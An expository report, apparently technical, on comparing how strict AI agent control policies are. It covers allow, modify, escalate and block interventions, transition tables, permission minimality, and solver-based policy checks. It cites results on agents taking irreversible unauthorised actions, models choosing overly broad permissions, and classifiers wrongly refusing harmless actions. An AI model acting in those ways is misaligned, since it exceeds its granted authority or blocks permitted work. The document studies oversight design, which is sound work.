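Handing off to an expert is incomparable with continuing, because the expert may do things that the original agent would never have done, yet a threshold rule places it between continuing and quitting. Quitting is stricter than both. Letting a reviewer rewrite an email freely is incomparable with allowing the email as written for the same reason.

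A better task score can come with weaker control. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the controller with the stopping rule raised the overall score but caused more critical errors, meaning irreversible actions without the required authorisation. The rules that lowered the score caused fewer of these errors.

Still, knowing what works best helps a company choose among the interventions that meet its strictness requirements. If the account numbers must never reach the auditor, the company can't allow the email or let a reviewer release the full file. It can still remove the numbers or block the email, and removing the numbers is better if the auditor needs the order list.

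Measured results, such as how often reviewers release account numbers by mistake, can also help a company choose between modify and escalate, although the two remain incomparable in restrictiveness.

A policy that picks the best action in each state may also be looser than the old policy in some states and stricter in others. In the online ALFWorld test, the agent under the feature-based controller finished about 37% of episodes without a handoff or an early stop, up from 25% under the threshold rule. The share of episodes that ended in quitting also rose slightly, from 26.7% to 28.3%. These totals do not show which episodes changed or which option replaced which.

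## What is lost when every change is counted as stricter or looser

A **transition table** shows what such totals leave out by counting how many actions moved from each intervention under the old policy to each intervention under the new one. To make one, a company runs both policies on the same logged actions and records the two resulting interventions for each action.

Suppose the company that wrote to the auditor revises its policy for all outgoing email and tries both versions on 1,000 logged emails. These counts are hypothetical:

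| Old policy | New: allow | New: modify | New: escalate | New: block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 775 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 800 |
| Modify | 12 | 38 | 45 | 5 | 100 |
| Escalate | 8 | 25 | 22 | 5 | 60 |
| Block | 0 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 795 | 78 | 82 | 45 | 1,000 |

The two policies assign the same intervention to 865 emails, which lie on the diagonal from 775 to 30. Another 35 moved to a stricter intervention. The old policy allowed 25 of these, and the other 10 went from modify or escalate to block. Thirty moved to a looser intervention. The remaining 70 switched between modify and escalate, which are incomparable for these emails because only modify rules out a leak of account numbers and only escalate guarantees a human decision.

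So slightly more than half of the 135 changes have no direction. If a report has room only for "stricter" and "looser", its writer has to force those 70 into one of the two columns or drop them. There are several ways to do this:

| How the company counts | Stricter | Looser | Net | Counted as unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate ranks above modify | 80 | 55 | +25 | 865 |
| Modify ranks above escalate | 60 | 75 | −15 | 865 |
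| Modify and escalate tie | 35 | 30 | +5 | 935 |
| Only whether the email went out as written | 25 | 20 | +5 | 955 |
| Only whether the layer blocked the email | 15 | 10 | +5 | 975 |

The net result ranges from +25 to −15 across the rows, although the arithmetic in each is correct. Forcing an order on two interventions that cannot be compared hides the choice of which to call stricter, and treating them as tied hides any switch from one to the other. A net figure also hides changes in opposite directions, and a two-way split hides the interventions in the middle.

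### Forcing an order

The top two rows differ only in how the company ranks modify and escalate. Forty-five emails moved from modify to escalate, and 25 moved the other way. If escalate ranks higher, the 45 count as stricter and the 25 as looser, and if modify ranks higher, the labels swap. Someone who reads only "net +25" cannot tell that the plus sign depends on which action the company ranked higher.

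An average score has the same weakness, since whether it rises or falls can depend on which of modify and escalate is scored higher. Suppose allow scores 0, block scores 3, and modify and escalate score 1 and 2 in some order. The average rises from 0.340 to 0.377 if escalate scores 2, but falls from 0.380 to 0.373 if modify does.

The totals in the transition table explain why. Under the new policy the layer modifies 22 fewer emails, escalates 22 more and blocks 5 more. Writing *m* and *e* for the scores of modify and escalate, the average therefore changes by

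(22 × (e − m) + 5 × 3) / 1,000.

This is negative whenever modify scores more than about 0.68 points above escalate. The company cannot determine how big that gap should be from logged email, however much it collects.

The most detailed evidence on how often real systems contain such pairs concerns permissions rather than interventions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, studied the access an agent receives before it starts work. Security teams try to grant the smallest access that is enough for the task, and Xu checked whether a smallest one exists.

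Google and Microsoft publish tables of which permissions authorise which operations. Xu used 23,852 entries for Google's services and 22,305 for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft's email, files and user directories. If M(s) is the set of operations that permission *s* authorises, then *s* is no larger than *t* when

M(s) ⊆ M(t).

A grant can combine several permissions, and its footprint is every operation that any of them authorises. A grant is sufficient if its footprint covers the task. It is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint that fits strictly inside its own.

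This is the same inclusion test that ordered the interventions, but Xu applies it to everything an agent could do while it holds the grant, not to the outcomes of one proposed action. Xu's percentages therefore show how often the test leaves real products unranked, not how often modify has to be compared with escalate.

Xu built tasks from the tables, for example by grouping Graph operations whose addresses start with the same two parts, and listed every minimal grant for each task. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of Graph tasks had no single smallest grant, depending on the type of authorisation, though the 33.3% figure comes from only 24 tasks. For tasks built from Google's resources, the share was 3.2%. None of the 1,500 tasks in a third collection had this problem, mostly because its tables record how callers prove their identity, not what they may do. How often the problem arises therefore depends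 heavily on how a vendor divides up its permissions.

One of the Google tasks is to read information about a project in BigQuery, a database service. Two grants are minimal:

| | "bigquery" | "cloud-platform.read-only" |
|---|---|---|
| Operations authorised | 286 | 565 |
| Operations that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

A company worried about snooping would call the left-hand grant smaller, and one worried about damage would choose the right-hand one. A permission covering only what the two share would be smaller than both and still sufficient, but Google doesn't offer it. The auditor's email had a similar gap, since none of the four listed interventions both trimmed the file and held it for review.

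Xu scored each grant on the three measures in the table and on whether it reaches any administrative functions. For 28.7% of incomparable pairs on Google, at least two of these four measures ranked the grants in opposite directions, so which grant counted as stricter depended on the measure chosen. The same was true on Graph for 23.4% of incomparable pairs when an agent acts for a signed-in employee and 15.7% when it acts under its own identity.

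Benchmark designers have mostly kept such cases out of their tests. According to Xu, ToolPrivBench discards scenarios in which it is unclear which tool has more privilege, and FORTIS arranges its tools so that one is always the smallest. Even so, human reviewers of FORTIS disagreed with 7 of 200 sampled labels, mainly over whether one broad tool or several narrow ones counted as the minimum. Inclusion is least likely to give an answer in that kind of comparison.

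### Forcing a tie

A company that doesn't want to decide whether modify or escalate is stricter might give them the same rank. The 70 emails that switched between the two then count as unchanged, so the report shows 935 unchanged emails instead of 865 and omits the switches.

Much has changed for the people involved. Forty-five emails used to have their account numbers removed automatically and now wait for a reviewer, who could release them in full. If the company's reviewers approve nearly everything, as Claude Code's users do, most of those account numbers will now leave the company. Another 25 emails used to wait for a reviewer and are now trimmed and sent without review.

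Microsoft's scale has many ties of this kind. Almost every Graph permission has a "privilegeLevel" from 1 to 4, and Xu gave each grant the level of its highest permission. On this scale, 67.4% of incomparable pairs tie when an agent acts for an employee, and 74.4% tie when it acts under its own identity. For an agent acting under its own identity, a task that involves listing and creating permission grants has two minimal solutions. Both are level 4, though one gives access to 355 operations and the other to 11.

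The scale also tied about 61% of comparable pairs, in which one grant plainly contains the other. When Xu counted each distinct pair once instead of once for every task it appeared in, the gap between incomparable and comparable pairs was −0.6 points in one mode and +3.2 in the other. So the scale is coarse for both kinds of pair, not especially bad at incomparable ones. Two grants at level 4 could be equal, nested or incomparable, and a reader can hardly tell which from the level alone.

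A cruder scale makes this worse. Google publishes no levels, so Xu reconstructed a five-step ladder from the FORTIS benchmark. The three versions of this ladder tied 90.7% to 98.7% of incomparable Google pairs. The version that uses only the type of web request, such as reading or deleting, tied 92.0% of incomparable pairs on Google and 89.0% to 92.0% on Graph, which suggests that the number of ties depends more on the scale than on the permissions.

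Ties become a serious problem once people use a scale to grade behaviour. Xu gave six leading models 285 Graph tasks, each with a shuffled list of grants that would all work. Some were minimal and others were strictly larger than a minimal one. The instruction was to pick the grant with the least additional authority. Over 1,708 decisions, the results were:

| The chosen grant was | Share of decisions |
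|---|---|
| Minimal | 99.0% |
| Smallest by number of operations | 74.1% |
| Smallest on all four measures | 66.7% |
| No better than another option on any measure, and worse on at least one | 22.1% |

A benchmark that checks only for minimality would give an almost perfect score. The bottom row is the most damaging result, because no sensible weighting of the four measures would favour those grants. They still count as minimal because each omits some operation that the better-scoring option includes, so neither footprint contains the other. In 18.1% of decisions, the chosen grant authorised at least twice as many operations as the narrowest option on the list.

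The models may have lacked information. In a separate experiment, every option was minimal, and the models picked the narrowest one 54.6% of the time when they saw only the permissions' names. When Xu also showed how many operations each grant authorised, the figure rose to 79.9%. Real agents write their own requests instead of choosing from a list, so these rates don't predict how often agents ask for too much. The rates do show that treating all minimal grants as equal ignores a difference that the models could partly act on.

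The diagonal of a transition table can contain hidden ties too. Thirty-eight emails received "modify" under both of the company's policies, and counting them as unchanged is right only if both policies remove the same data. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two responses that share a label but differ in content. In one scenario from their tests of agents that offer help without being asked, an agent had permission to send a family message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". One model sent exactly that, and a human judge accepted it. Another added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the judge rejected the message as excessive. Both responses belong to the highest of the study's four action levels.

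### Reporting only the net

Under the new policy, 38 of the 60 emails that the company's reviewers used to receive leave the queue and 60 others join it, for a total of 82. A manager who saw only the totals could not distinguish this from adding 22 emails to the old queue. The number of allowed emails falls only from 800 to 795, but the new policy stops allowing 25 emails and starts allowing 20 others. If one of those 20 holds the account numbers, the net drop of five is no reason to think the new policy is safer.

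Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, measured this kind of reshuffling in image classifiers. A "lottery ticket" is a small part of a neural network that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone, which makes it an appealing replacement that needs less computation. Kim placed each classifier behind a gate that accepts its answer if its confidence is high enough and otherwise sends the image to a person. Kim set the confidence cutoff so that about 10% of images went to review with the full network, then kept the same cutoff for the smaller one.

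Replacements with similar accuracy changed 7% to 10% of the gate's decisions. One was slightly more accurate than the original (97.94% against 97.49%) and still changed 9.69% of the decisions. If the review rate had stayed at exactly 10%, half of those changes would have added images to the review queue and half would have removed them, so nearly half of the images in the queue would have been new. A dashboard that tracked accuracy and queue length would have shown nothing unusual.

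This can happen because the classifier's answer depends on which label has the highest probability, while the gate depends on how high that probability is. Confidence can fall from 95% to 70% without changing the answer. Kim proves that even when two classifiers give the same answer for every image, the gate's decisions can differ on any share of the images, from none to all.

Kim's flip rate adds up changes in both directions, so, unlike a net figure, it shows how much the routing changed but not whether people ended up reviewing more images or fewer. Kim also cautions that a changed decision is not necessarily harmful, and that measuring the harm would require a separate rate for each direction and a measure of how harmful each kind of change is.

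A net figure can also mislead when it measures quality instead of strictness. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of models at the same points in the same scenarios. In their study, "intervention" means the agent steps in to help. Twenty expert annotators, not users, gave the verdicts.

| | Qwen3.5-9B to Qwen3.8-27B | Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that intervened | +27.36 points | +28.89 points |
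| Share that annotators accepted | +14.43 points | −14.77 points |

Almost the same rise in intervention accompanied a better result in one pair and a worse result in the other. The Gemini figure is the sum of a 5.94-point rise in accepted interventions and a 20.71-point fall in accepted decisions to hold back. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped slightly more often when help was welcome, but held back much less often when restraint was justified. The paired models differ in other ways too, so the comparison cannot show that intervening more caused either result. It does suggest that the change in how often a model intervenes is a poor measure on its own.

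Medical researchers have argued for years about a net figure of this kind. To test whether a new blood test improves a model that predicts disease, they sort patients into risk categories with the old model and again with the new one, then count who moves up and who moves down. As *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* explains, Pencina and colleagues combined these moves into the net reclassification index, NRI = [P(up | event) − P(down | event)] + [P(down | no event) − P(up | no event)], where an event means developing the disease. Moving up is correct for patients who fall ill and wrong for those who stay well. The categories form a single scale and the outcome eventually becomes known, so every move has a direction and counts as right or wrong, which is not true of the company's emails. Even so, Takahara, Katakami and colleagues (2013),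 in *Risk categorization for calculating net reclassification improvement*, warn that the index depends on where researchers draw the category boundaries, and that many fields have no agreed boundaries. Pepe, Fang and colleagues, in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, describe a proof that a useless new measurement can produce a positive index if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, recommend that researchers who need one number report the improvement in net benefit, which weighs correctly identified patients against false alarms.

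### Splitting the interventions in two

The last two rows of the company's count avoid ranking modify against escalate. One row is based on whether the email went out exactly as written, and the other on whether the layer blocked it. Both questions have clear yes-or-no answers and give a net change of +5. But modify and escalate get the same answer to each question, so neither row includes any of the 70 switches between them. Of the 135 changes, the row for sending leaves out 90 and the row for blocking leaves out 110.

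Some evaluations measure one boundary between decisions carefully and the others less clearly. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model that answers "execute", "ask" or "refuse" for each action an agent proposes. They report an over-ask rate, the share of actions that should run but lead to a question, and an under-ask rate, the share that should lead to a question but run. At the setting they call balanced, the rates are 5.05% and 4.96%. Both have a clear direction because asking is stricter than executing.

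Chen and colleagues report that the model refused 92.68% of the actions that deserved refusal. The figure does not show how many of the remaining 7% or so ran and how many went to a person. If they all went to a person, the model's mistakes wasted some time, but if they all ran, those mistakes are the most dangerous ones in the test.

The reported rates also omit unnecessary refusals, although the other figures allow a rough estimate. The model was wrong on about 9% of the 1,436 test actions. Over-asking, under-asking and missed refusals account for roughly 6 points of that. The other 3 points must be actions that the model refused when it should have executed them or asked. The same sum for Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models in the comparison, gives about 12 points out of 27. Wrong refusals were therefore its largest group of errors, and neither directional rate includes them. (They do lower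 its F1 score for refusals, but so do missed refusals.)

If the company tracked only the boundary between allow and escalate, it would notice 18 of its 135 changes.

Evaluators can also lose a middle verdict, such as a warning, by merging it with one of the extremes. *CARE*, the shell-command checker with two thresholds, has a version that uses only fixed rules. When its designers calculated that version's accuracy, they counted both warn and deny as blocked. In the full version, a warning never reaches the user. Strong evidence turns it into a denial, and otherwise a language model decides between allow and deny.

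On 300 harmless tasks, the rules-only version denied 7 commands and the full version denied 1. Both versions keep every outright denial, so at least six of the seven must have been warnings, but the binary figures count all seven as wrongly blocked commands. When agents could try again for up to five turns, the totals were 16 and 4.

Whether a middle verdict such as "warn" should be grouped with "allow" or "block" depends on what the system does with it. In AgentTrust, an action with a warning still runs, so merging "warn" with "allow" would be reasonable there. But "warn" would then count as allowed in AgentTrust and as blocked in another system that also checks commands, and a comparison of their block rates would partly reflect that difference in classification.

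### Tests with only two outcomes

If a system has only two possible outcomes and one is stricter, every change is either stricter or looser, so counting changes that way loses no information. Several tests of how models respond to a new policy have two outcomes of this kind.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested five models that read a record of an agent's behaviour and a written policy, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". Each model judged the same 200 records under a strict policy and a lenient one. Both policies covered the same risks, but the strict one treated any violation as unsafe, while the lenient one required the violation to be clear and significant.

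Switching to a more lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Of the 516 changes, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should. The net change is therefore almost the same as the total number of changes, so a single figure describes the result fairly.

A clear direction still doesn't prove that the policy's meaning caused the change. Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy in ways that three annotators agreed left its meaning intact. Moving the exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the rate at which a judge's verdicts changed when an identical prompt was repeated. That rate was as high as 6.8% for one judge. A company that uses a model as one of its checks should therefore expect some of the changes in its transition table to come from noise or wording.

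Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tested image filters that either pass or block a picture. Their benchmark gives each filter the same picture under different policies. A medical site might permit nudity that a family site forbids, so the correct answer changes with the policy. When two policies require opposite answers for a picture, the main measure, the Policy Shift Score, credits a filter only if it answers correctly under both.

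That rule penalizes filters that ignore the policy. If half of the correct answers are "block", a filter that blocks everything has an accuracy of 50% and an F1 score of about 67 out of 100, but it gets one side of every pair wrong, so its Policy Shift Score is zero. On one part of the benchmark, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-3B came close to this pattern, with an accuracy of 50.0%, an F1 of 65.9 and a Policy Shift Score of 2.0. The larger of the two filters that Song and colleagues trained averaged an F1 of 76.9 and a Policy Shift Score of 72.1 across the whole benchmark.

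The pair score would also work with four interventions. An evaluator who knows that an email needed a reviewer can mark "modify" as wrong without deciding whether it was too strict or too lenient.

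## Testing whether one policy is stricter on every possible request

A log shows how two policies differ on the actions that agents happened to propose. If both policies consist of written rules, software can compare them on every request that could arise. Cloud companies already do this for access-control policies, which either allow or deny each request.

A new policy can stand in four relations to an old one:

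| Requests that the new policy allows | Result |
|---|---|
| Exactly those that the old policy allows | Equivalent |
| All of those and some others | More permissive |
| Only some of those | Less permissive |
| Some that the old policy denies, but not all that it allows | Incomparable |

This is the inclusion test that produced the partial order of interventions, applied to sets of requests. Changing a decision between allow and deny always makes a policy stricter or looser, so two allow-or-deny policies are incomparable only when each denies a request that the other allows.

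### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Nobody can list every request, because file names alone can take an astronomical number of forms. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe how Zelkova, a tool at Amazon Web Services (AWS), avoids the list. Zelkova turns each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the policy's allow statements and D₁, D₂ and so on its deny statements, the formula is

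P = (A₁ or A₂ or …) and not (D₁ or D₂ or …).

To find out whether policy X allows anything that policy Y denies, Zelkova gives a solver the formula "X and not Y". The solver looks for a request that makes the formula true, or proves there is none. Zelkova then runs the solver again with X and Y swapped, and the two results together show which of the four relations holds.

In one example, X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and its answers. Y lets everyone read every file in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Y allows every request that X allows, so Y is at least as permissive. Y also allows many requests that X denies. For example, students can read the class roster, and a stranger can read the answers because Y's deny statement names only students.

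Wildcards in file names make the worst cases extremely hard to solve, but Backes and colleagues found that 99% of real questions took less than 160 milliseconds. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) traces the idea of testing whether one policy is stricter than another back two decades, to tools such as Margrave and work by Hughes and Bultan. Hughes and Bultan searched only up to a fixed bound, so their method could miss a difference beyond it.

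Cedar is an open-source language from AWS in which every rule begins with "permit" or "forbid". Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a toolkit that compares two sets of Cedar rules and reports one of the four results for each combination of user type, action and resource type.

In AWS's example, a photo-sharing app lets users view their own photos and lets everyone view public image files. A developer splits this rule into shorter ones, including one that forbids access to private photos. Cedar Analysis reports that the new rules are "less permissive" for both viewing and commenting, because owners can no longer open their own private photos. When the developer applies the privacy condition only to the rule about image files, the result is "equivalent".

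Reading such a report line by line can mislead. If viewing is "more permissive" and commenting is "less permissive", the two policies are incomparable overall, even though that word doesn't appear in the report.

The solver also returns a concrete request. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) rewrite the rules of a to-do-list app in which interns may not create lists. The analysis finds a request by an intern named Aaron to see a listing of the lists he owns, which the old rules allowed and the new ones deny. Encoding and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average across their example policies.

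### Two rules that come out incomparable

Suppose the company that wrote to the auditor has one rule for outgoing email and considers replacing it:

- **Old rule:** permit the email if the recipient is on the approved list.
- **New rule:** permit the email if it contains no account numbers.

The solver finds one request that only the old rule permits and another that only the new rule permits, which proves that neither rule is stricter. The old rule permits the email with the account numbers because the auditor is an approved recipient, but the new rule denies it. The second request is to email a price list to a journalist, which the old rule denies because the journalist isn't on the approved list and the new rule permits.

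"Every possible request" means every request that the designer's description of the system permits. If the mail server can't send to unapproved addresses and the designer adds that fact, the comparison no longer includes the journalist's email, and the new rule becomes plainly less permissive. A wrong description can also hide a problem. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app where band members may download their own band's album. If the description records only that someone has the role "band member", members of any band can download it, and no later check of the rules will reveal the mistake.

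### Policies that depend on what happened before

*Tether* also orders policies by permissiveness, but for agents that run shell commands. Its monitor runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, observes which files and network addresses the command touches, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. It also tracks how sensitive each file is. If an agent copies a confidential inventory into a public report, the report becomes confidential, and a command that could upload it before the copy now fails.

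A comparison must cover every action in every state. Policy A is at most as permissive as policy B if, in every state, B allows every action that A allows. Under this ordering, the policies form a lattice, with "always deny" at the bottom and "always allow" at the top.

A company can tighten a Tether policy without running a solver by writing a new policy that "requires" the old one. A computer-checked proof shows that a policy never allows a request that its required policy denies, so the new policy is at least as strict as the old one, whatever other rules it contains.

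In a live run, a policy that is stricter on every possible request can still allow an action that a looser policy stops. Suppose two policies differ only in that the stricter one denies copying the inventory, and an agent proposes the copy and then the upload. Under the looser policy, the copy succeeds, the report becomes confidential, and the monitor stops the upload. Under the stricter policy, the copy fails, the report stays public, and the upload goes through. The stricter policy was right to allow the upload because the two runs were no longer in the same state.

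With one set of rules, *Tether*'s monitor blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could model and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. This is good evidence that written rules can control a coding agent, at least for the kinds of action the monitor can observe.

### Two yes-or-no questions for four interventions

None of these tools compares policies that can also modify or escalate. The following test, an original construction, gets around this by asking two questions about each request:

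1. Does the layer modify or block it?
2. Does the layer escalate or block it?

| Intervention | Modify or block? | Escalate or block? |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | No | No |
| Modify | Yes | No |
| Escalate | No | Yes |
| Block | Yes | Yes |

The new policy is at least as strict as the old one on every request if and only if, for both questions, every "yes" under the old policy is also a "yes" under the new one.

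To prove this, take any single request and consider what the old policy did with it.

- If it allowed the request, both answers were "no", so every new intervention passes. That is correct, because allow is the least restrictive.
- If it modified the request, the new policy must give a "yes" to the first question. Only modify and block do, and they are the only interventions at least as restrictive as modify.
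- If it escalated the request, the second question leaves escalate and block, for the same reason.
- If it blocked the request, both answers must be "yes", which leaves only block.

The test therefore accepts the right interventions for each request, and so for all of them together. ∎

It works because {modify, block} and {escalate, block} are **upper sets**: each contains, along with any member, everything more restrictive than that member.

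To run the test with existing software, a designer writes each question as a permit/forbid policy, with "permit" standing for "no". Cedar's command-line tool has a check called "implies" for whether one set of rules permits only what another permits, and two such checks, one per question, are enough. Running them in reverse as well gives the full result:

| Results on the two questions | The new policy is |
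|---|---|
| Both equivalent | The same on every request |
| Less permissive on at least one, equivalent on any other | Stricter |
| More permissive on at least one, equivalent on any other | Looser |
| Anything else | Incomparable |

Suppose the company's old policy removes account numbers from any email and allows everything else. The security team drafts two replacements that handle emails to unapproved recipients more carefully.

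| Email | Old policy | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved recipient, no account numbers | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Approved recipient, account numbers | Modify | Modify | Modify |
| Unapproved recipient, no account numbers | Allow | Escalate | Escalate |
| Unapproved recipient, account numbers | Modify | Block | Escalate |

Draft A gives the same answers as the old policy to the first question and two more "yes" answers to the second, so it is stricter. Draft B also adds two "yes" answers to the second question, but it loses one on the first, for an email with account numbers to an unapproved recipient, so it is not stricter on every request. Under Draft B, a reviewer could release account numbers that the old policy always removed, even though the team might describe the draft as the old policy plus some extra review.

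Draft B would pass if the layer removed the numbers before holding the email. Testing a policy that uses this combined intervention requires a third question, "Does the layer block the email?", because the answer to the first two is "yes" whether the layer holds a trimmed email or blocks the email.

### When modifications differ

The proof assumes that "modify" only removes things and always removes the same things. Suppose the old policy removes whole account numbers and the new one leaves the last four digits. The answer to the first question is "yes" for both, so the test wrongly passes the new policy.

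The remedy is to replace the first question with one for each item that matters, such as "Does the layer make sure that the last four digits don't go out?" The new policy now fails, and any email with an account number is a witness. If one policy removes account numbers and the other removes phone numbers, each has a "yes" that the other lacks, and they are incomparable. (An edit that removes everything should count as a block.)

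The original test needs another question when a policy can substitute one action for another. If the new policy redirects the auditor's email to the compliance office, the test wrongly counts the change from allow to modify as stricter. A designer can also ask whether the layer rules out every outcome that the agent didn't propose. Allow and block do, and so does escalate if the reviewer can only approve or refuse, but redirecting the email does not. The new policy fails this question and the old policy fails the first one, so the two are incomparable. Comparing two policies that redirect email to different offices requires a question for each office.

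If the test has one question for every outcome that someone cares about, it becomes set inclusion again, and more and more pairs of policies become incomparable. May, Gunter and colleagues, in *Strong and Weak Policy Relations*, found the same difficulty with websites' privacy policies, where a small difference in vocabulary can make two similar policies incomparable. For example, one site uses a visitor's name to contact the visitor and to tailor pages. Another uses it to tailor pages and to analyse usage anonymously, and doesn't store the name. Neither list of purposes contains the other, yet a visitor who accepts all three purposes and ordinary storage times can accept either site.

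A company can take Bob's approach and compare each policy with a fixed limit instead of with the other policy. Zelkova's users write such limits as policies. Vatsa and colleagues use both "ceilings", which the finished policy must not exceed, and "floors", which it must allow. A language model writes the policy, and Cedar's checker returns a counterexample whenever a draft breaks a limit. Of 200 policies written this way and compared with a separately prepared reference, 178 were equivalent to it, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policies directly. The limits clearly help, but a policy can meet them and still be wrong if whoever wrote them misread the requirements.

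### Counting the requests that differ

One witness proves that two policies differ without showing by how much. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, therefore count the requests on each side. Their tool, Quacky, reports two numbers:

- the number of requests that P₁ allows and P₂ denies
- the number of requests that P₂ allows and P₁ denies

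Two policies can be compared by measuring how much each allows that the other does not. If both amounts are zero, the policies are equivalent. If only one is zero, the other measures how much more the less strict policy allows. If neither is zero, the policies are incomparable.

To test Quacky, Eiers and colleagues made 546 altered versions of 29 real AWS policies, for example by removing a condition or replacing a list with a wildcard. Adding up their results gives 308 versions that were more permissive than the original, 50 that were less permissive, 156 that were equivalent and 32 (6%) that were incomparable. Most of the alterations were meant to loosen the policy, so real edits probably produce incomparable policies more often than this.

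A published mistake by AWS shows what counting adds. In December 2021, AWS changed the policy for its automated support systems and accidentally let them read the contents of customers' stored files. AWS later removed that permission. Assuming that resource names have at most 100 characters, Quacky gives these counts:

| Version | Actions allowed | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
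| With the mistake | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| Corrected | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

Eiers and colleagues describe the effect of the mistaken permission as almost an order of magnitude, but by their figures, removing it cut the count by only about 20%. The other 22 new actions, which AWS kept, multiplied the count by more than 10⁶⁶. Anyone who used the count to measure danger would wrongly worry more about those 22 actions than about the mistaken permission.

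The count is so large because it includes every string of characters that could name a file, whether or not the file exists. Quacky can restrict the count to a company's own files if given a list of them, but every request still counts once, however likely or harmful it is.

Counting possible requests can mislead badly, as the two email rules show. Suppose there are a million possible recipients, 50 of them approved, and every email either contains account numbers or doesn't. The old rule then allows 50 kinds of email that the new one denies, while the new rule allows 999,950 that the old one denies. Eiers and colleagues suggest using such totals to decide which of two incomparable policies is "objectively more permissive", and by that standard the new rule is far looser. But if nearly all the company's email goes to the 50 approved recipients, the new rule might block more messages than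 it newly allows, and only observed traffic can show whether it does. The two counts are still worth reporting, as long as nobody reads them as frequencies.

### What these tools cannot check

AWS already uses this technology for agents. Its AgentCore service checks each request that passes through its gateway against Cedar rules. The tool for writing those rules uses automated reasoning to flag policies that are too permissive or too restrictive. But the guarantees cover only the written rules and the facts supplied to them.

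Model-based judgements can enter the comparison only as inputs. For example, a rule might depend on whether a scanner found account numbers, and the solver considers both possibilities. The result then holds whatever the scanner finds, provided that both policies use the same scanner. If the new policy uses a new scanner, the solver can assume one email that only the old scanner flags and another that only the new one flags. The two policies are then incomparable, even if their rules are identical.

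*Tether* has a related gap. In its two benchmarks, 28% and 22% of the runs required a judgement about content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious. *Tether* suggests adding a trusted classifier, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

**Masking and other edits** are not covered by Cedar's permit and forbid rules. Millstone and colleagues, whose system attaches such edits to Cedar rules as notes, point out that two policies can permit the same calls yet return different fields. Proving that one is stricter would require a formal description of every edit and the data it applies to, which they leave to future work. The item-by-item questions can be used to compare what two policies require the layer to remove, but not to establish that a filter finds every account number.

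A reviewer's answers don't appear in the rules. If the company replaces its human reviewers with software that approves everything, the answer to the second question is still "yes" for every escalated request, so the test detects no change.

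## Comparing policies over logged actions when some changes are incomparable

A solver compares written rules, so it can't show how often a filter misses an account number. Running two policies on logged actions tests the real filters, at least on the requests that agents happened to make. The company can compare its old and new email policies in six steps:

1. Publish the transition table, with counts of stricter, looser, incomparable and unchanged actions.
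2. Test whether either policy is stricter overall.
3. Recalculate the net change under every compatible ranking.
4. Find the weights on the interventions that would reverse the result.
5. Measure the harm, lost work and reviewer time that a strictness figure stands for.
6. If the policies are still incomparable, report that and name the person who chooses between them.

For the company's 1,000 emails, the four counts are 35 stricter, 30 looser, 70 incomparable and 865 unchanged. They add up to the total, so readers can tell if a report leaves out the 70.

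### Testing whether one policy is stricter overall

The new policy **dominates** the old one if no upper set (a set that includes everything stricter than its members) shrinks and at least one grows. Apart from the empty set and the full list, whose counts can't change, the four interventions have four upper sets:

| Upper set | Old policy | New policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 40 | 45 | +5 |
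| Modify or block | 140 | 123 | −17 |
| Escalate or block | 100 | 127 | +27 |
| Modify, escalate or block | 200 | 205 | +5 |

The "modify or block" set shrinks under the new policy, so the new policy does not dominate the old one. The other three sets grow, so the old policy does not dominate the new one either, and the two are incomparable over these emails.

Using a single scale can hide this. If escalate ranks above modify, "modify or block" is no longer an upper set, because it leaves out escalate. The test then covers only the other three sets, all of which grow, so it wrongly classifies the new policy as stricter overall.

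Suppose the security team writes another draft that allows 780 emails, modifies 105, escalates 70 and blocks 45. The four totals are 45, 150, 115 and 220. Each is higher than under the old policy, so this draft dominates it.

### Why upper sets are enough

The test relies on a theorem from probability theory. For two policies run on the same number of actions, these statements are equivalent:

- No upper set shrinks.
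- The average score does not fall under any scoring that never gives a stricter intervention a lower score.
- It is possible to pair every result of the old policy with a result of the new one so that the new intervention is at least as restrictive in every pair.

*Targeting Without Transfers* (2026) states the first two conditions side by side. Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien's *Stochastic Inequalities on Partially Ordered Spaces* (1977) connects the scores to the pairing. Mathematicians usually credit this result to Strassen's *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* (1965), but Lindvall's *On Strassen's Theorem on Stochastic Domination* (1999) points out that Strassen mentioned it only briefly, as one application of a more general theorem.

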